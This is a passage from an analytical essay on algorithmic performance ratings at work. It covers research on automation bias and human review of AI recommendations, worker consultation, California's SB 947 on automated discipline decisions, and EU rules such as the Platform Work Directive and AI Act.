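The weight w should depend on what the person knows. Suppose an algorithm gives two technicians a 2, their manager would give both a 4, and she always averages her rating with the algorithm's. Both technicians get a 3. The first deserves the 4, having spent months on an assignment that the software did not record. The manager has no extra information about the second, who deserves the 2. Both final ratings are wrong by a point. She should have overridden the algorithm completely for the first technician and accepted its rating for the second.

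In the experiment, this habit raised prediction errors by 20–61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed people which information the algorithm used, but not how it combined that information, and errors fell by 25%. In a third, they steered people to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of information it lacked, and errors fell by 34%.

This is a better reason for openness than winning managers' trust. A manager who knows that a score is based only on customer surveys can tell that it leaves out mentoring. But predicting sales differs from rating people. Few participants will have had strong feelings about the products, whereas a manager who likes an employee can easily convince herself that she knows something the software doesn't take into account.

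### Approval without scrutiny

Reviewers can also fail by changing too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that this bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether users are accountable.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct biased AI recommendations in personnel decisions. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five job candidates. Four candidates were equally qualified, two of them white and two from one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unsuitable. The first scenario had no AI. In the others, participants saw recommendations that the researchers had made neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.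 The analysis covers 528 people and 1,526 scenarios. The table shows how often the recommendations, and then the participants, favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

| AI's advice | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
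| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Participants copied the AI's bias almost exactly when it was moderate and resisted it only slightly when it was severe. In some conditions, even participants who described the AI's recommendations as poor followed them.

The four suitable candidates were equally good, so a participant who used the AI as a tie-breaker did not choose a worse candidate in any single case, and the discrimination appears only in the totals. Participants were members of the public recruited online, often with little experience of hiring, and they would never have to work with the people they chose. Even so, many real promotion decisions are close enough for a recommendation to decide them, and a busy manager may spend less than four minutes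 on one.

Professionals with money at stake did not do much better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. In the HR version, the applicants had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the professionals earned more if the person they hired had solved more sums. Some professionals had help from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, while others had help from one that took both into account and strongly favoured men.

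The second group was told that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were still just as likely to follow its advice as the first group were to follow the fair AI's. The discriminatory AI was somewhat more accurate (91% compared with 85% for hiring), so participants had a financial reason to follow it. In later interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

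The fair AI reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, and some of the professionals overrode its advice to suit their own preferences. So human review failed to stop the biased system and partly undid the fair one's benefit. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concludes in its summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

### Checking AI drafts, including budgets

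Managers also miss mistakes in text. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave 813 managers 20 minutes to check up to five documents with planted errors. HR managers checked job descriptions and finance managers checked budget documents. Their scores, from 0 to 1, combined the share of errors they caught with the share of their corrections that were justified. Managers who believed an AI tool had written the drafts averaged 0.48.

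Managers who believed that a human employee had written the documents did about equally well, so the low score probably has more to do with checking documents quickly than with attitudes to AI. The managers seem to have known that they were missing things. Nearly all in the AI tool group asked for a second review when it was free, and 45% still did when an unnecessary request would cost them money.

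A third group believed that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them. This made no difference on average, but among managers whose firms already list AI agents on their organisation charts, the label lowered the score by about 0.07, from 0.44, and the managers took less responsibility themselves. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports that one manager told the researchers about an AI agent called Kevin, and said that people at the firm respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. The subgroup was small, so this finding is less certain than the finding that scores were low overall, but an employer loses nothing by calling the software a tool.

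Better AI may make reviewers less careful. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with higher-quality AI judged applications less accurately than recruiters with lower-quality AI. If a system is nearly always right, people have little reason to keep checking it. A better system also makes fewer mistakes, so a firm might accept less careful review. But the remaining mistakes will often involve unrecorded facts, such as a promise or an illness, and the firm depends on alert managers to catch them.

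### Recruiters who searched for themselves

Some of the evidence is more encouraging. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. Jobindex's recruiters search a database of CVs for suitable people and contact them. Since 2023, an AI system has first shown them a list of recommended candidates, which they can examine or skip. The database hides names, photos and gender.

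Kaya and Bogers compared the resulting lists for fairness between qualified men and women. The AI's lists were the least fair. Recruiters who skipped the recommendations made fairer lists, and recruiters who looked at the AI's candidates and then searched for more made the fairest.

The recruiters decided when to use the AI, partly according to how difficult the job seemed, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from the others in other ways. Kaya also works for Jobindex. But one plausible reason review worked better at Jobindex than in the experiments is that the recruiters did their own search instead of just choosing whether to agree. A personnel department could copy this by having managers look for evidence missing from the AI's summary of an employee before they approve its rating.

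### Rules for better review

JPMorgan lets managers use an internal chatbot to help with performance reviews. Its guidelines warn that the tool is no substitute for human judgement, and managers can't use it to assign scores or decide promotions, according to Bloomberg Government's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025). These limits leave the decision with the person most likely to know about a special assignment or a promise, and give managers no recommended score to copy.

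No study seems to have tested JPMorgan's rule, and drafting may still affect the score. *Narratives in Subjective Performance Evaluations* describes an experiment in which supervisors had reasons to be more or less favourable to an employee. These reasons influenced the text of their reviews, but less when they also had to give a number. One suggested explanation is that people want the text and the number to match. If so, a manager who starts from a glowing AI draft may raise the score to fit it. It would be safer for her to decide the score and the main points before the AI writes them up. David Walton, an employment lawyer, advises employers to start with content that a person wrote instead of giving an AI a pile of notes.

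A ban on AI scores can also make ratings less accurate when the evidence is objective but noisy. In Rilke and Sliwka's *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (2026), language models were more accurate than human raters with this kind of evidence. JPMorgan's rule therefore makes more sense for an analyst than for a telephone salesperson whose results are all on record.

Where a firm does let AI recommend scores, it could ask managers to make their own judgement before they see the AI's. This should make uncritical approval harder, but none of these studies tested it directly, and it could encourage the habit of averaging. A manager who has written down a 4 and then sees a 2 may well settle on a 3. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes instead asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it doesn't use. The paper proves, in a simplified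 model, that this gives more accurate predictions than asking people for their own forecast, because people make random errors. A firm could combine the two ideas by having managers list the important facts about an employee's year before they see the AI's score and the information behind it. They would then change the score only for facts missing from that information.

Firms should also have managers record a reason for each override. A useful reason gives information that the system lacked and someone else could check, such as "on the migration project from March to June", whereas "strong team player" could justify almost anything. This rule has some indirect support, since the demand forecasters did better when they relied only on information the algorithm lacked, but nobody has shown that written reasons improve personnel decisions. The rule could even make managers approve more of the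 system's recommendations, if they have to write a paragraph to disagree but can approve with one click. Firms could avoid this by also asking for reasons for a random sample of approvals. They also need a way to keep some reasons confidential, since a reason may include details of an employee's illness.

Humphreys recommends that firms look for patterns in managers' overrides. A manager with real knowledge should sometimes lower a rating as well as raise one, because software also misses bad behaviour. If upward and downward corrections were equally likely, a manager's eight overrides would all be upward only 1 time in 256. But a one-sided pattern doesn't prove leniency, because the software may underrate a whole team, such as couriers who serve locked apartment complexes. The firm should ask the manager about the pattern before assuming bias. If it simply penalises disagreement, managers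 will learn to repeat the software's score.

Checking how the overrides turned out would be more informative. A firm could see whether employees whose low ratings were raised by a manager went on to do as well as others with the same final rating, preferably as judged by a different manager. Hoffman and colleagues point out that their method needs only data that many firms already have. They tested it as a way to detect bad overrides, but not as a policy for reducing them.

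Finally, firms should give little weight to scores that cover only a small part of a job. If the errors in a score and in a manager's opinion are independent, and neither is too high or too low on average, the most accurate combination is:

weight on the score = variance of the manager's errors / (variance of the manager's errors + variance of the score's errors)

If a ticket count leaves out so much that its errors have three times the variance of the manager's, it should get a quarter of the weight. This assumes that the errors average zero, so the firm would first have to subtract lenient managers' usual generosity. The weight should be lower still if employees can raise the count without doing useful work. This rule follows from statistics and the economics of incentives, but the studies of AI review have not tested it. A fixed weight is only a starting point, because a fact such as a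 three-month assignment elsewhere can justify ignoring the count.

Human review takes time, which firms usually buy the software to save. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best way to divide fact-checking was to let AI decide the cases in which it was confident and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. This would be risky for dismissals, because a system can be entirely confident that a parcel arrived late but have no information about the locked gate that delayed it. An employer could save time more safely by letting software settle low-stakes matters, such as shift swaps and holiday dates, so that managers can focus on decisions about someone's pay or job.

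## Should workers be consulted and able to challenge decisions?

The person under review usually has information that the software lacks, and the human reviewers who check the software often lack it too. The analyst remembers what her manager promised her, the courier saw the locked gate, and Ben knows which colleagues he helped at their desks. Unions and many labour lawyers therefore want employers to consult workers before installing a system and to let them contest its decisions afterwards.

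Workers are consulted before anyone has a score, so consultation can reveal problems that affect many people, such as a scoring system that penalizes couriers who serve apartment complexes. It can't reveal facts that arise later, such as a promise made afterwards, and few people will mention a dying parent at a staff meeting. A right to contest decisions can bring such facts to light, provided the employee learns that software played a part, can see which facts it used and thinks an objection is worth the trouble.

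An employee who contests a rating has a reason to exaggerate, as does a department head who wants a bigger budget. The firm can still gain from hearing them, because checking one claim takes far less work than searching for everything a system might have missed. If a technician says she spent March to June on another project, one email to the project's leader can settle it.

### The consultation experiment in three German firms

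The OECD paper *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025) reports the most direct test of consultation, a laboratory experiment with workers from three German manufacturing firms. The researchers altered a simulated algorithmic management system in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and members of the works council (a body elected by a firm's staff to represent them) discussed how the technology should work. They agreed on a design that they believed kept the productivity gains and improved the jobs.

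A simulation seems a good basis for talks between workers and managers. Workers may not be able to tell from a vendor's slides what a target will be like to work under, and managers may not know how much output they would lose by relaxing it.

However, the finding about productivity is the opinion of the people who made the agreement, and people tend to think well of a compromise they have just negotiated. Their opinion doesn't show that output held up after a year of real use. Aloisi and De Stefano go further than Milanez's paper when they write that consultation "preserved productivity gains while improving job quality". Milanez calls for studies with more participants, industries and countries to confirm the result.

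Germany is also an unusually favourable place to try consultation. German firms need their works council's agreement on how they use technology to monitor performance, so a manager who wants the system has a strong reason to compromise. An American employer without a union can hear workers' objections and still install the system it has already bought. The experiment covered productivity and job quality, so it offers no direct evidence that consultation makes ratings more accurate or dismissals fairer.

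Some evidence from outside the laboratory fits the experiment. TUAC cites research from Nordic countries in which the harms of algorithmic management, such as stress and lower job satisfaction, can be milder where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. However, firms that give their workers influence may be better employers in other ways too. Much of the remaining evidence consists of case studies, such as those in Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues' *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management* (2025), a working paper of the International Labour Organization.

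### Why consultation can change little

In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms said they already consulted workers, but TUAC points out that they mainly consulted managers, not other workers. A head of department can probably say what the firm wants from a new scoring system, but is less likely to know that technicians split one problem into three tickets, or which addresses have a gate that stays closed until nine.

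Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system just before it is installed, when the firm has already signed the contract. They want unions to bargain over whether to introduce a system and how to design it. At one German telecoms company, the works council negotiated agreements that require management to consult it before buying new technology and to outline plans for digital tools two years ahead.

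Even a works council with strong legal rights may not understand the software. INCODING, a European research project on algorithmic management, studied a German industrial company and a German delivery service, and concluded that neither works council could analyse and shape the technology. The delivery service uses an app to match orders with drivers. Management strongly denied using the app's data to discipline anyone, while the works council said this happened informally. A works council that can't inspect the system has little chance of proving such a claim.

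Workers may also have good reasons not to share some of their knowledge. *Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) describes a case in which a system centralised knowledge and left workers with less power, even though managers had not set out to create a surveillance regime. A warehouse worker who explains her shortcuts to the system's designers makes herself easier to replace. She will probably do so only if she trusts the firm to keep another informal agreement, that it won't use them against her.

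Firms could make consultation more useful by running a proposed system on last year's records and showing several teams the results. Employees who know what happened that year could point out where the scores are wrong and why. This would reveal work the system commonly misses, such as mentoring or time on loan to another team, before anyone lost a raise because of it. The firm would have to choose cases carefully, since colleagues shouldn't see each other's ratings. Nobody should use the exercise to reopen last year's decisions.

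### California's SB 947

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, which its supporters call the No Robo Bosses Act. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that Newsom signed three other workplace laws the same day, including one that restricts AI surveillance that infers workers' emotions.

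From then on, an employer in California may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision. If the reviewer can't corroborate it, or concludes that the system's output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces, lists evaluations, personnel files, work samples, peer reviews and witness interviews as examples of evidence the reviewer may use, but it also allows corroboration from the same data that produced the output. This is weaker than the requirement described in CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, which says a manager will need to go through these sources.

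Suppose software flags a driver employed by a delivery firm for 12 late parcels, which were delayed by locked gates. The reviewer can open the log, count 12 late parcels and approve the dismissal without phoning the driver or learning about the gates. If the reviewer already knows about the gates, she should conclude that the output is incomplete, and the firm then can't use it. The law therefore helps most when the reviewer knows the employee, although it doesn't require this.

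An employer that relied primarily on a system must also give the employee a separate written notice, in plain language, at the same time as the decision. The notice has to state four things:

- The employer relied primarily on an automated system.
- A human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.
- The employee can contact a named channel, with a human at the other end, for more information and to ask about his or her data.
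- The employer may not retaliate against an employee for using these rights.

On request, the employer must then provide a "meaningful, objective description" of the employee's own data that the system used. This could help employees spot omissions. For example, a technician who learns that the system used only tickets closed between January and December can see that it left out her four months on another project.

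But she learns this after the decision, and SB 947 gives her no right to appeal it. The employer has to give her a contact but doesn't have to reconsider the decision or respond to her objection. An employer that wants to find missing facts would do better to send the same description a week before it decides.

The June version of the bill was stronger than the law Newsom signed. The table compares the two, taking the June version from *SB 947* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

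| | June 2026 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the rights | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| The reviewer's task | An independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the system's own data |
| What the worker can obtain | A copy of up to 12 months of data, the system's output and other evidence behind the decision | A description of the employee's own data |
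| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned for pay, promotion and most other employment decisions | Banned as a way to punish workers for using their legal rights |

The change to the reviewer's task matters most when context is missing, because an independent investigation would normally include a conversation with the employee, who could mention a sick child or an agreement with a former manager. The removal of contractors also matters because Amazon treats its Flex drivers as independent contractors. Drivers like Stephen Normandin would probably not benefit from SB 947 unless they could show that they are legally employees.

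The final law, SB 947, also doesn't cover ordinary ratings, raises or promotions. The analyst whose manager promised to back her for a senior post has no rights under it if a ranking puts someone else first. A performance improvement plan might count as discipline, but the law doesn't define "discipline".

### Enforcement and the meaning of "primarily"

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, and each violation carries a civil penalty of $500. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have let employees sue. BSA, a trade association for software companies, welcomed the removal in a letter about the amended bill.

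A penalty of this size may not pay for careful review. If an employer cared only about the money, it would compare:

chance of a penalty at which review pays for itself = cost of the review / penalty

Suppose a proper review takes an experienced manager four hours and costs $200. If the penalty for skipping it is $500, the chance of being penalized would have to reach 40% before the penalty alone made the review worthwhile. Few dismissals are likely to carry that high a risk. The deterrent is a little stronger than this because the enforcers can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, and CDF Labor Law mentions reinstatement as a possible remedy. A large employer that skips every review could also face hundreds of penalties at once.

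Whether an employer must send a notice depends on the word "primarily", which the law does not define. If a manager averages her own rating with the system's, as people in forecasting experiments tend to do, the system's rating has half the weight, and it is hard to say whether she relied on it primarily. An employer that wants to avoid sending notices has a reason to describe every such decision as the manager's own.

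Under SB 947, once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. But employees have to find out about the system first. SB 7, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed in October 2025, would have required employers to give notice before using such a system, but the final version of SB 947 requires notice only with a decision. If an employer fails to send that notice, the employee may never suspect that software was involved.

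### What employers object to

Business groups opposed SB 947 from the start, and some of their objections are reasonable. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the bill would regulate low-risk uses, impose heavy compliance costs on businesses of every size and expose them to expensive lawsuits over any mistake. California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) also objects to regulating low-risk uses, on behalf of farmers.

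The definition of an automated decision system is broad. It covers software, with or without AI, that uses data analytics to produce a score, classification or recommendation, if that output helps with a human decision and materially affects people. Databases and calculators are exempt. A list of late arrivals is therefore presumably just a database, but a program that turns the list into red, amber or green labels may be an automated decision system. A restaurant owner could easily have one without realising it. CDF Labor Law advises employers to begin by listing every tool that scores, ranks, flags, schedules or evaluates workers, which takes time even if most of the tools turn out not to be covered.

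Still, owning such a tool creates few duties, since the review and notice requirements apply only when an employer disciplines or dismisses someone based mainly on its output. A restaurant that does this twice a year has to check two decisions and write two short notices. The cost argument was stronger against SB 7, which Newsom vetoed, objecting to its "unfocused notification requirements" for even innocuous tools. Employers also face less risk of litigation now that employees can't sue under the law themselves.

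BSA objects that SB 947 overlaps with other rules. California's regulations against employment discrimination by automated systems have been in force since October 2025, and the state's privacy agency also regulates automated decisions. Legislators responded by letting employers that comply with SB 947's notice rules skip similar notices under other state laws. But businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy act must still follow the privacy agency's rules, so the firms with the most software will often have to comply with both those rules and SB 947.

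The most serious objection is that the law could push employers back towards worse decisions. The Chamber's coalition says it will discourage tools that could reduce bias. California employers can generally dismiss an employee without giving a reason, unless a contract or another law prevents it. SB 947 therefore requires notice when a manager relies on a well-tested score to dismiss someone, but not when the manager acts on a hunch. That isn't obviously an improvement, given how much ratings vary with the rater. Requiring a short explanation and a review for every dismissal, whether a person or a tool recommended it, would avoid this problem. It would also cost more, and business groups would presumably have opposed it too.

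Some of the support for the bill is also weak. Its supporters cited the Resume Builder survey, which provides little evidence of how many employees software has actually dismissed.

Supporters should worry as much as employers that review could become a formality. The experiments on biased recommendations suggest that many reviewers will agree with the system. The employee then receives a letter under SB 947 stating that a human corroborated the decision, which may make the employee less likely to object and the employer more confident than it should be. A union can negotiate something better, such as requiring the reviewer to hear the employee first. The law lets a collective agreement replace it if the agreement explicitly waives the law, sets out pay and conditions, and protects workers from algorithmic management.

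### What European law adds

The EU has several overlapping sets of rules, and the strongest cover a small part of the workforce. The Platform Work Directive applies to people who find work through apps such as ride-hailing and delivery services. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Two days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still urging governments to act (*EU*, 2026). The Brussels Times reports that the European Commission also called on them to act quickly (*EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Until a country passes its law, a courier there may struggle to use the new rights against a platform.

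Those rights go well beyond California's. A platform must inform workers about its automated systems, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and discuss the facts behind it with a contact person. They can also request a review of decisions such as a suspension, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

This directive is the best of the current rules for bringing personal circumstances to light, because it gives workers someone to tell. A courier could explain the locked gate, or a week in hospital, and the platform would have to give a reasoned answer. But the directive gives office workers no rights, and broken promises are least of a problem for the platform workers it does protect, because they rarely have informal agreements with a manager.

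The AI Act covers ordinary employers. With some exceptions, it classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for decisions on hiring, promotion or dismissal, or for evaluating workers' performance. Before using such a system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. It must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027.

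The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system seriously affects them. They can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The analyst could learn that the ranking counted recorded achievements and ignored her year on the database migration. She could then tell the firm about her manager's promise, but the Act doesn't oblige the firm to look for the promise or honour it. Aloisi and De Stefano add that these rules don't cover management software outside the Act's definition of AI, and simple formulas can do as much damage as a language model.

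Workers have had some protection since 2018 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or the worker's consent, the worker can demand human intervention, express a view and contest the outcome. The right to express a view lets employees give explanations that only they know.

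But an employer may be able to avoid this by having a manager approve each decision, so that it is no longer fully automated. The employee could then have fewer rights, even if that manager never disagrees with the software. The EU's Court of Justice limited this loophole in 2023, when it held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might cover an AI rating that managers nearly always accept, but a court would have to decide what "strongly" means at work, just as California's courts will have to interpret "primarily".

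Privacy rules also leave much of management unregulated. Aloisi and De Stefano point out that an employer can handle data lawfully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want the planned Quality Jobs Act to give every worker the right to know which systems, data and criteria shape important decisions, and the right to an independent human review. Employers would have to suspend harmful systems and would remain responsible for software they bought from a vendor. That responsibility would help with the unclear accountability that worried managers in the OECD's survey.

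The European Commission had not yet proposed the Quality Jobs Act on 30 November 2026. Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president responsible for it, hoped the Commission would adopt the proposal in early December. The European Parliament and member states could then change or reject it, so employers can't yet know what it will require.

### Who will speak up

A right to challenge a decision reveals missing context only if people use it. Roughly speaking, an employee will object if:

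chance of success × value of a better decision > cost of objecting

Suppose a low rating costs an employee a $1,000 raise and she thinks an objection has a 20% chance of success. The expected gain is $200, which may not seem worth two evenings of writing and an awkward month with her manager. She would probably fight a dismissal with the same odds. A firm that waits for complaints will hear about its worst mistakes but miss many small ones, and it will hear more from people who are confident or have other job offers. Asking every employee to check the facts before the rating is final would take each a few minutes and reduce this imbalance.

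SB 947 forbids employers from punishing workers who use their rights under it. That may prevent open reprisals, such as demotions, but subtler ones, such as no longer offering someone good assignments, are hard to prove.

Employees find it harder to bring up a promise than an illness. An analyst who writes that her manager promised her a post puts him in a difficult position, especially if he had no authority to promise it. He may deny it or say he was only encouraging her. If she still hopes for his support next year, she may prefer to say nothing. A firm could make this easier by letting managers challenge the system's results on an employee's behalf. The manager could then say that he made the promise and explain what she did in return, and a committee could decide whether the firm should keep it. None of the laws described here requires firms to let managers do this.

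### Budgets remain largely outside these rules

All these rules protect individual workers, so they barely affect how a firm divides money among its teams. A team head who loses two posts because of a formula has not been disciplined or dismissed. A department's budget isn't personal data, and the AI Act's list of high-risk employment uses doesn't mention budgets. The Act probably covers a system that sets each employee's raise, but not one that decides how much each team has for raises.

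The law becomes relevant when a budget cut eliminates jobs. SB 951, another of the laws that Newsom signed in September, requires employers to add information about AI to the advance notices that California already mandates for large layoffs, relocations and closures. This applies when AI or automation wholly or substantially causes the job losses by replacing or automating the work. The new duty may not apply if a budgeting system closes a team because it underestimates the team's value, since the software chose the team but didn't replace anyone's work. Executives have also usually settled the budget by the time staff receive a notice.

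Firms can set up their own right of reply for budgets with little extra work. Finance could send each team head the draft allocation and the facts behind it, and allow a week for corrections that someone else can confirm. In the example of the two borrowed engineers, the head of team A would see the engineers' work counted in team B's total and object, and team B's staff lists would show where the engineers came from. A general complaint that the team is overworked would not qualify, because every team would then send one.
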